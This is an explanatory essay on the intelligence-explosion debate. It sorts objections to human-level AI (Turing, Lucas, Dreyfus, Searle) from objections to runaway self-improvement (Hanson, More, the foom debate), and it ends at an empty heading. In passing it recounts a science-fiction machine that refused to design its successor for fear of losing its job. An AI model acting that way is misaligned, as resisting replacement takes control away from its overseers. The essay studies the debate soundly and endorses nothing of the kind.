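# Objections to Human-Level AI and Objections to an Intelligence Explosion

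## What each kind of objection denies

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines that can design better machines set off accelerating improvements that leave human ability far behind. People who doubt that it will happen give two different reasons. Some hold that machines cannot match human thought, or will not for a very long time. Others grant that machines may match it, but deny that the machines would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate. The two objections rest on different evidence. Deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, has made the first much harder to defend since about 2012, but people still dispute how it affects the second.

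### The argument of 1965

Both camps are still arguing over a passage by a British statistician. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and in the very next sentence concluded that such a machine would bring on an explosion. How people might get to such a machine comes two paragraphs later, in a reply to a critic. With the pieces in order, the argument runs:

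1. People can build a machine with ordinary human intellectual attainments.
2. If they can do that, they can probably build an ultraintelligent machine "at double the cost".
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines design better ones in turn, and there is then "unquestionably" an intelligence explosion.

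Objections to human-level AI dispute step 1, while objections to an explosion dispute step 2 or step 4. Step 3 is hard to dispute because it follows from the definition. Against step 2, someone might suppose that humans are already near a limit on intelligence, or that whatever method produces a machine as clever as a person offers no easy way to produce a cleverer one. Step 4 is easier to dispute because "better" does not specify how much better or how soon, and the step relies on the word "unquestionably" instead of an argument about rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection directly, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs into a bottleneck, meaning an input such as computing power or data whose scarcity limits progress however much thinking is available.

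Good did answer two other objections in that passage, but neither reply addresses diminishing returns. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the usual way. The "double the cost" line is Good's reply. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

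Good also thought it more likely than not that all this would happen within the twentieth century. It didn't, but no machine had reached step 1 by 2000, so step 4 was never tested. His failed prediction is therefore evidence only against his timing of the early steps.

### Three terms

Human-level AI is a machine that performs the full range of human cognitive tasks about as well as people do. Authors set different thresholds for it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires only a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, who could not do the job of a leading AI researcher. Good changed his starting point over time. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, guessed that machines would go from inferior to superior at about the point where one could do its own programming. Good (1962) began with a machine at the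 level of a "baby Newton", which people would educate, teach how it was built, and ask to design a larger and more economical model. By 1965 he was starting from a machine far more capable than any person. A lower threshold makes the first step of the argument easier to believe but leaves more to be shown in the later steps.

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each better system helps to build the next. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase in the 2000s, and people now mean at least three things by it. Whitfill and Cunningham sorted the recent uses in a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the phrase to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.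 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* only for a fully autonomous system that designs and develops its own successor.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic essay, uses two of these meanings in a newsletter quoted in Cunningham's (2026) *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of usage since 1965. He distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to compound. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, complain that research labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" also conflate very different ambitions, from a program that revises its own output to one that conducts AI research.

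Whether the sceptics are right depends partly on what "recursive self-improvement" means, because two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it "is happening". In the loosest sense, it has been happening for as long as engineers have used computers to design computers. In Anthropic's sense, it had not happened by June 2026 and was not inevitable. Autonomy also doesn't guarantee speed. A company could hand all of its research to machines and still see progress slow down if each advance took more work than the last. Defined only as AI improving AI, the term doesn't specify whether progress speeds up or whether people take part.

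An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to keep accelerating and quickly carry AI far past human ability. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) meant roughly this when they wrote of human-level AI leading "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute (the computing power used to make a model).

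Chalmers quotes an early sketch by Yudkowsky in which machines at human level take two years to double their own speed. The next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics rules this out, as Chalmers says, but that is a weak objection to an explosion in the ordinary sense. Human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limit, and most people would still call it an explosion if the process stopped a thousand times beyond the human level.

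### The sorting question

One question separates the two kinds of objection: if machines equal to the best human AI researchers arrived tomorrow, would the objection still stand? If their arrival would refute it, it was an objection to human-level AI. If it would survive, and would still give a reason to expect no runaway, it is an objection to an explosion. (The second condition is there because "no machine will ever write a great novel" might survive too, and an explosion does not need novels.)

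John Danaher (2012), in *The Singularity: Overview and Framework*, arranged the positions on a scale: no human-level AI, human-level AI, AI beyond the human level, and an intelligence explosion. A sceptic can accept AI beyond the human level and still reject an explosion. The sorting question can be used to identify roughly which positions on this scale an argument rejects.

A machine that did AI research as well as the best human researchers would disprove the claim that machines cannot understand language, because the job includes reading papers, arguing with colleagues and writing up results. Good also expected his machine to need great facility with ordinary language, and thought it very possible that natural language is an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. A philosopher might answer that the machine does all this without *really* understanding. The machine's arrival would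 not refute that objection, but the objection concerns what goes on inside the machine rather than what it can do, so it does not count against human-level performance or an explosion.

The objection that good ideas get harder to find still applies when machines do the research, because their arrival doesn't make the next discovery as easy as the last. Chalmers illustrates how this could prevent an explosion with a series in which a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the series continues forever, the machines end up about 21% more intelligent than the one that started it. Each machine designs a better one, as in step 4, but there is no explosion. Whether returns in AI research fall this fast is an empirical question.

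"Intelligence is not a single quantity" bears on both claims. A machine might be ahead of a person on some abilities and behind on others, with no fair way to add them up, so it may not make sense to call a machine "as intelligent as" a person. The sorting question mostly avoids this problem because it is about a job rather than a score. The objection is stronger against an explosion, because one ability could grow explosively while the others lag behind. Chalmers responded by restating the argument for an explosion without the word "intelligence". His version needs some capacity, such as programming ability, for which any gain brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems that have it. That capacity must also correlate with other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning.

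Danaher took this restatement as grounds for calling the dispute over general intelligence a red herring. That seems too quick. The restatement turns the objection into a question of fact, whether the abilities rise together, and Chalmers himself calls that question nontrivial. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a split in their model, where "narrow" skill at improving AI algorithms can accelerate while the "broad" skills that matter to the economy lag. The restatement also raises a mathematical worry. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a "proportionate" gain makes sense only for a quantity that one can multiply. If levels of a capacity can only be ranked, so that no system can be called twice as capable as another, then nobody can state the claim of proportionality.

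### Why the two claims do not fall together

A proof that no machine can do AI research as well as a person would also rule out an intelligence explosion, because an explosion has to take AI far past human ability, including in research. Chalmers observes that self-improvement could in principle begin from a system well below the human level, but the process would still have to pass that level. An objection that human-level AI is only a long way off implies that an explosion is at least as far off.

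Refuting the objection removes an obstacle near the start of the argument but does not change how well steps 2 and 4 are supported.

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by some date, and gives an explosion a 20% chance if it does. The joint chance is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%. If machines then improve a great deal and the forecaster raises the first figure to 95%, the joint chance becomes 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. The increase is a good reason to take an explosion more seriously. But this progress hasn't answered any of the objections to an explosion, and the forecaster still sees an 80% chance that human-level AI would not lead to one.

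The main source of doubt has changed. The forecaster initially put 94% on there being no explosion, and 70 of those 94 points came from the belief that human-level AI would not arrive. The figure is now 81%, and only 5 points come from that belief. The other 76 rest entirely on arguments about what happens after human-level AI. A sceptic who had never examined those arguments closely, because the case against human-level AI seemed strong enough, now depends on them for nearly all of their doubt.

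In 2024, Bales and colleagues similarly judged that the deep learning revolution had made human-level AI more plausible, and that neither proponents nor critics of the singularity had made a fully convincing case.

### Two complications

Strictly speaking, an explosion requires automated AI research, although the example treats human-level AI as the requirement. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of human AI researchers without human help. A system might do that work and still be very bad at running a restaurant or judging a legal dispute. Bales and colleagues note that an argument like Good's works for skill at designing and training deep-learning systems alone, provided that gains in that skill lead to further gains. Forecasters have increasingly separated skill at AI research from general ability. According to Cunningham's survey, *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel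 Kokotajlo and others, distinguishes a "superhuman AI researcher" from a superintelligence that beats the best human at every cognitive task. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further, using a mathematical model to argue that self-amplifying progress need not begin at any particular level of capability.

The forecaster may therefore have multiplied the wrong number. Someone who gives human-level AI a 30% chance might give automated AI research 45% because it requires less, and with the same 20%, the chance of an explosion is then 9% instead of 6%. Automating AI research could also take longer than automating most other work. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its models could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in the judgement needed to choose goals. If machines acquire that judgement last,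 they could equal people at most other work while AI research still depends on humans.

Automation also happens in stages. Cunningham quotes three milestones from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. At "adequacy", the machines can just barely keep a field going with no people in it, though removing the people would slow it down. At "parity", removing the machines would slow the field more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", the field would speed up if the people left.

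The other complication is that evidence about whether machines can match people may also change the 20%, which the example held fixed while the first figure rose. People learn that human-level AI is near by watching a particular method succeed, and methods differ in how far they can go. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction produces human-level intelligence every day but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain, is not obviously extendible either, since past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

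Suppose the forecaster's 20% was an average over two equally likely routes, with 5% if human-level AI came by brain emulation and 35% if it came by machine learning. Once machine learning is clearly the route, the relevant figure is 35%, and the joint chance is 0.95 × 0.35, or about 33%. The same evidence has raised both numbers, but it could just as well have lowered the second. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in AI algorithms has historically depended on ever larger amounts of computing power, and that electricity and capital may limit its further growth. If human-level AI arrives by a method that depends on computing power in this way, the machine researchers will need more chips and power stations for their next step, however good their ideas are.

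## 1950 to 2007: objections that machines could not match people

The best-known arguments against thinking machines either predate Good's paper or don't address it. They are about whether a machine could do what a person does, or have what a person has, and hardly any are about what would happen next. Some of these arguments, if sound, would also rule out an intelligence explosion, because a machine that can't do research can't do AI research. Others wouldn't rule one out even if they were entirely true.

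### Turing's list

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer storing about 10⁹ binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He then answered nine objections.

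Some of the nine objections don't claim that machines would lack any ability. The theological objection is that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, and God gave souls only to people. Turing replied that this puts an odd limit on God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant or a machine. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing answered that by this standard nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks, and people get by on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Even if Jefferson was right about what machines feel, they could still do better research than anyone. The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful to believe in. This isn't an argument, and Turing suggested consolation instead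 of a refutation.

Two more objections concern the imitation game itself. The first is that a digital computer moves between separate states, so it may be unable to imitate the nervous system, which is continuous. Turing replied that the computer only has to give the right sort of answer. It could pass for an analogue calculating machine when asked for the value of π by picking at random from values between 3.12 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities. The second objection is based on extrasensory perception. Turing took it seriously, called the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming", and proposed putting the players in a telepathy-proof room.

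Some people also objected that a machine would never do certain things, such as have a sense of humour, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought they had mostly reached these conclusions by induction. Every machine they had seen was ugly, served one purpose and had very little memory, so they took these to be features of machines in general. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same explanation for why most scientists of Turing's day had rejected the idea of a thinking machine. Generalising from past machines is reasonable, but it is unreliable when the next machine differs in the respect that limited the earlier ones. Memory was one such limit, since a store of even a thousand digits was rare until shortly before Turing wrote.

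### Originality and rules

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. This objection bears more directly on an intelligence explosion than any other on Turing's list. Research means finding out things that nobody yet knows how to instruct a machine to find, so if her remark holds for all computers, no computer will ever do AI research by itself.

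Turing gave several replies. The cleverest was that Lovelace was describing the evidence she had, and that the Analytical Engine itself might have been a counterexample. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that can originate things. But this doesn't show that any such machine exists. Turing also said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had hurried his calculations of what they would do. This reply is weak, since a person's careless arithmetic doesn't make a machine original, and Turing didn't expect it to silence his critics. But he was right that people undervalue the work of deriving consequences, because they assume that whoever knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them.

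Turing's best reply comes at the end of the paper, where he discusses machines that learn. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he estimated, sixty people working for fifty years might write the whole program for the game, if they discarded nothing. (That makes about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits if they worked every day of the year.) He preferred to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and teach it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil. If so, nobody would have ordered the pupil's later behaviour in Lovelace's sense, even though somebody wrote the program that learned it.

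In the same pages Turing came close to the idea of an explosion. He suggested that most minds resemble a nuclear pile below its critical size, because an idea put into one produces on average less than one idea in return. A few minds are "supercritical", and one idea can set off a whole theory. If each idea leads on average to 0.8 of another, the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which adds up to 5, but if each leads to 1.1, the total grows without limit. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical and did not claim to know. However, his chain reaction was among ideas in a single mind. He also expected machines to help write their own programs in the near future, but he never combined the two thoughts into Good's sequence of machines that design better machines.

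The argument from informality of behaviour starts from a broken traffic light. A driver may have one rule to stop at red and another to go at green, but neither says what to do when both lights come on. No set of rules covers every case, yet people cope anyway, so the argument concludes that people aren't machines. Turing agreed that nobody could write the complete rulebook, but objected that the argument confuses "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, with "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that govern a person's body. A machine needs laws of the second kind, and the traffic light example gives no reason to think that people lack them. Failing to find such laws would not prove much either, because even a simple machine's laws can be hard to find. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he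 defied anyone to predict its replies by watching it.

### Gödel's theorem

The mathematical objection, also on the list, grew into a literature of its own. A formal system is a fixed set of starting assumptions and rules for deriving conclusions from them. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic contains a sentence that amounts to "this sentence cannot be proved in this system". If the system could prove that sentence, it would have proved a falsehood. So the system can't prove it, and the sentence is therefore true.

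The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, built an argument on this:

1. A machine is a physical version of a formal system.
2. So for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a sentence that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

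Turing had replied in advance that people also make mistakes, and that catching out one machine is a "petty triumph" because a cleverer machine might answer the question. Lucas thought he only needed to beat one machine at a time, because anyone who believes that the mind is a machine has to say which machine. Lucas then produces a sentence that machine can't prove. Giving the machine an extra routine for generating such sentences doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new unprovable sentence.

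The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* the system is consistent, the sentence is true, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, and nobody is in a position to know that about a machine as complicated as a brain. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Lucas reasonably replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, while people drop a contradiction when they notice one. But people can be willing to correct their mistakes without knowing that none remain. Lucas admitted that there is no absolute proof of consistency and fell back on the view that people must assume their own consistency if they are to think at all.

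C. H. Whiteley's reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and applied it to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that the sentence is true and say so, but nobody concludes that Lucas has a lesser mind than his readers.

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989 and *Shadows of the Mind* in 1994. In the second book he argued that mathematicians can't be following any procedure they could know to be sound, because they would then also know the truth of a sentence the procedure can't prove. This reasoning doesn't rule out a procedure too complicated for anyone to check, or one that sometimes makes mistakes.

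The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives the usual view that the argument, if sound, would show that no machine could have the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. Yet Lucas thought that people could build a machine to reproduce any particular piece of mental behaviour, and that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect. He called the questions on which they fail "niggling, even trivial". His argument implies that machines can't recognise certain mathematical truths, but it's hard to see why anyone would need those truths to design a chip or train a network. Penrose's view is a stronger objection to machines doing research, because he thought that human understanding in general depends on something no computer can do. If so, machines might fail at any research that calls for understanding, including research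 on AI.

Even then, people might build something else. Chalmers points out that Penrose regards the brain as a physical system that relies on unusual quantum processes, and engineers might learn to use those processes too. In a later exchange with the logician Selmer Bringsjord, Chalmers added that even an ordinary computer might assemble a device more powerful than itself if it could observe and manipulate such processes in nature. Lucas, discussing Turing's supercritical machines, allowed that a complicated enough assembly of valves and relays might begin to have "a mind of its own" and answer Gödel's question correctly, but he would then refuse to call it a machine. That preserves his thesis as a claim about machines, but the thesis then doesn't rule out artificial minds.

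### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned the objection Turing had illustrated with a broken traffic light into a full-scale attack on AI. He compared the field to alchemy in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and expanded his case in the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Most AI programs of the time stored facts as symbols and applied explicit rules to them. Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't work like that. A strong chess player sees at once which part of the board matters and only then starts working through moves, while a program had to work through moves from the beginning. He also argued that because almost any fact can matter in some situation, a program needs rules for picking out the facts that matter now, then more rules for when to apply those rules, and so on without end. He thought people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and long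 practice let them make sense of a situation before they start to reason about it.

Dreyfus had stressed how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost to a program written at MIT. The defeat was embarrassing, but it did not affect his main argument, because chess has fixed rules and does not require a player to work out which facts about the world are relevant. A better reply was already available in Turing's distinction. A computer must follow its program exactly, but the program need not contain rules about chess or traffic. It may contain only rules for adjusting the strengths of many simple connections, and the skill may then come from practice. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus allowed for this, since he accepted that the brain might be a mechanical system of a "subsymbolic" kind, such as a network of simple units. So Dreyfus was denying only that explicit rules for a skill could match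 human performance. If writing such rules had been the only method, his argument would also have ruled out automated research and an intelligence explosion, but deep learning later used networks that learn from practice instead.

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, made the attack with the largest practical effect when he reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. In his 1973 report, he blamed much of the field's disappointing record on the "combinatorial explosion", the speed with which possibilities multiply as a problem grows. Suppose a program plans by trying every sequence of actions, with ten actions to choose from at each step. It would have to try a million sequences for a six-step plan and 10²⁰ for a twenty-step plan. Researchers got good results on toy problems and expected to scale them up, but no computer could handle the larger problems. Where a program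 did work well, Lighthill thought, the programmers had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, so its success was little evidence of progress towards general intelligence. Britain cut its support for AI research afterwards.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, replied that AI researchers had known about this problem from the start. Much of their work was finding ways to search selectively, as people must also do. Lighthill could point to their failures so far, but he had no proof that they would keep failing. Those failures support "not for a long time" much better than "never".

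Lighthill's arithmetic could also apply to an intelligence explosion. In his example, each tenfold increase in computing power lets a computer look one step further ahead, so a computer a million times faster can look only six steps further. If progress in AI depended on this kind of search, even machines equal to the best human researchers would need ever larger increases in computing power for the same gain. Read this way, combinatorial growth passes the sorting test as an objection to an explosion, though Lighthill didn't use it as one. He was writing about whether the machines of 1973 were on the way to general intelligence, and he thought they weren't.

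### Searle's room

The American philosopher John Searle published the most famous of these arguments in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which Chinese characters to send back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. Like a computer running a program, he manipulates symbols according to their shape, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

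According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this just puts a second system inside the man's head. The dispute depends on whether one trusts the intuition that nothing in his head understands Chinese, and it remains unsettled after more than forty years.

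Searle's objection doesn't need to be settled to assess an intelligence explosion, because his thought experiment grants that the man's answers are perfect. If the questions were problems in chip design, the man, working very fast, would send out designs for better chips without understanding those either, and the chips would work just as well as if he had. Chalmers sets the objection aside for this reason, measuring intelligence purely by what a system does.

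### An explosion on paper: 1985 and 1993

Meanwhile, a few people set out to develop Good's argument. Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) gave dates for a series of milestones. He expected a general theory of problem solving between 1986 and 2035, and machines that improve themselves and understand English five to ten years after that. Self-improvement comes before human-level AI in this sequence. He also expected the hardware for a human-level machine to cost only about $100,000 by 2005, so in his forecast the ideas would take longer to develop than the hardware.

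Chalmers also credits Solomonoff with the argument for a "speed explosion", in which faster computers speed up the machines that design their successors. Yudkowsky's shrinking doubling times are a later version of this argument. Solomonoff also considered what would happen if the number of artificial researchers grew quickly. Unlike Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, these arguments are about rates. They assume that every doubling takes about the same amount of work, which a critic could check.

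Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, reached a far larger audience. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He treated the possibility of a machine equal to a person as the controversial part of the argument. If such a machine was possible, he saw "little doubt" that people could soon build a more intelligent one.

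### The 1998 symposium

The economist Robin Hanson thought that the idea had provoked thousands of conversations but very little criticism. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's claims, including Good, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad DeLong. Thirteen people commented, but none of these five did. Vinge replied to each comment, and an open discussion followed on the email list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for future technology.

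Hanson's own comment contains the objection that matters most for the later debate, which is that improvements get harder because people usually make the easiest ones first. People who expect a runaway, he wrote, picture an engineer whose job is to make itself 1% smarter. They assume that being smarter speeds up the work and that the next 1% is no harder than the last, and under those assumptions intelligence does go to infinity in a finite time. Hanson gave examples in which progress slowed or failed to speed up. Students learn how to learn, yet the value of more schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had made chip engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up the growth of computing power, because chips became harder to design as the engineers got better.

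A small change to the speed explosion shows how much depends on this. Say that the first doubling of speed takes two years.

| Work needed for each doubling | Calendar time for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months | Explosion |
| Twice the last | 2 years, 2 years, 2 years, 2 years | Steady growth |
| Three times the last | 2 years, 3 years, 4½ years, 6¾ years | Slowdown |

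The machines design faster machines in every row. Hanson had no data on which row described AI, and his examples from schools and factories only show that the first row can't be assumed without an argument. He also argued more generally from economics that cheaper thinking is a one-off fall in the cost of some kinds of production, which normally causes a one-off jump in output. It doesn't by itself make output grow faster permanently.

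Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, was unusual in stating explicitly which claim he doubted. He was sure that people would eventually achieve human-level AI, but he didn't believe that much greater intelligence would follow quickly. Cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence, he observed, and they hadn't worked out how to make anyone smarter, so he saw no reason to expect a machine at the same level to do better. Running the machine faster would help, but it would still have to wait for experiments and for the cooperation of slower people and institutions. More expected a "Surge", with large gains over years, decades or even centuries. His comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because they can't copy themselves or edit their own brains, while an AI system might be able to do both. This difference doesn't answer his point about waiting for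 experiments.

Other commentators doubted the runaway more briefly. The physicist Gregory Benford remarked that a "simple resistive term" can remove any singularity, meaning that something always impedes the growth. Alexander Chislenko warned that a program with the intelligence of an insect, given a million times more memory and speed, would yield "a lot of very fast insects". The added memory and speed would not supply better design methods.

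In his replies, Vinge said that he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and that he hoped for a slow transition because it would be safer. He also made the other side's case by imagining that 2050 had arrived without a singularity. The explanation he found most likely was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the best that software can do rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Lighthill's search problem involves the same relationship. Vinge offered the law as a reason why machines might never reach the human level, but it would still apply beyond that level if they did. He added that if engineers began to build their largest systems by unpredictable, "biological" methods instead of ordinary software engineering, he would take it as evidence that the singularity was coming.

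Vinge offered little support for a fast transition beyond an analogy with past progress and the observation that computers run simulations faster than brains do. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the email list that September, credited Vinge with admitting that the transition might be slower, but complained that he still needed an analysis to support the fast version. Many people would accept that minds might change beyond recognition over a billion years, but Vinge was claiming that this would happen within a few years. The discussion then moved on to each participant's own version of the singularity. Hanson (1998), in another post titled *Singularity*, gave up and said that he had been mistaken to try to focus the debate on Vinge's analysis.

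### Did the doubters stop at the first question?

None of the nine objections Turing listed concerns what machines would do after matching people, nor do the central arguments of Lucas, Dreyfus, Lighthill or Searle. This is no criticism of Turing's list or of Lucas, since both came before I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. Even Searle, who granted machines perfect performance, had no reason to ask what they might do with it, because his subject was the mind.

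In his replies to the symposium, Vinge recalled that the criticism he had met most often was disbelief in human-equivalent machines. More said the same about the people he knew of, but noted that his own doubts were the reverse. Both men moved among enthusiasts, so their accounts are not a survey of educated opinion. They are, however, consistent with the lack of interest in universities, where Good's paper had few readers. According to Chalmers, discussion of the singularity took place mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside academia. In *Introduction*, which opened a journal issue on the subject, Awret (2012) agreed that philosophers had taken little interest until recently.

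Even at the symposium, few commentators focused on acceleration. Vinge noticed that they objected most often to his claim that people could not know what superhuman minds would be like. Someone could reject this claim about prediction and still expect an intelligence explosion.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was among the few established academics to take up the subject. He organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. His published doubts, from 2005, were about extrapolating from computer hardware and about forecasts of a few decades, so they too were mainly about when the machines would arrive.

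## 2008 to 2017: objections that grant human-level AI and deny an explosion

In November 2008, Robin Hanson, who had run the 1998 symposium, and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long public argument on the blog Overcoming Bias, where they answered each other's posts through the last weeks of the year. Both expected machines to match human thought, but they disagreed about what would happen next. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the exchange with a transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom", the noise something might make if it suddenly swelled to an enormous size, became a nickname for an AI system improving itself from modest ability to overwhelming power within weeks or less.

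### One project or the whole economy

Hanson expected human-level AI to come first from scanning brains and simulating them on computers, which would make skilled workers cheap to copy. According to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Hanson forecast that the world economy would then double in somewhere between a month and a year, compared with roughly twenty years now. Growth would hold steady at that faster rate and be shared among many owners. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could pull ahead of everyone else combined.

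Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He pointed out that tools already improve other tools in cycles, and that occasionally a set of them gets better very quickly, but these bursts usually end. By his count, no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

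Hanson thought the closest thing to a real UberTool was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. Engelbart argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of a mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone else and used its own tools to improve its tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped the team much, because a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights that build up in a large community of makers and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI systems should do better.

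Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse helps an engineer edit faster but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, whereas an AI system that rewrites its own reasoning improves its ability to make further improvements. The difference is real, but such a system still has to find out which changes help, and that may take thousands of small insights too. Perhaps a million copies of the system could be the large community that Engelbart lacked. Hanson could accept this and still expect no single winner, because the copies need not all belong to one project.

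Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of a list of conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads grow when early wins make later ones easier or when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and they shrink when information leaks or firms need supplies from one another. Hanson thought information had become much leakier over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of rival forms, while farming and industry spread with far smaller gaps between winners and losers. Yudkowsky added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input, and thought it helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson couldn't see why AI systems would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools, and neither man had a measurement that could settle the question.

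Yudkowsky also argued that a gradual rise would be a coincidence. If the returns to self-improvement fall quickly, the process stalls, and if they hold up, it soon runs too fast for people to follow. People could keep pace only if returns stayed in a narrow band between the two. But the world economy seems to have stayed in such a band for a couple of centuries, which is why Hanson preferred to extrapolate from past eras of growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* later questioned whether that kind of extrapolation can constrain anyone's expectations in general. Extrapolation is weaker evidence here than usual, because the inventors' brains stayed the same through all those eras.

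Part of Hanson's forecast now looks wrong. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. But Hanson's point about small insights doesn't depend on uploading. A 2013 Econlib post agreed with him that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and without a decisive leader, but expressed surprise that he found superintelligence plausible at all.

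### What thinking earns when an AI reinvests it

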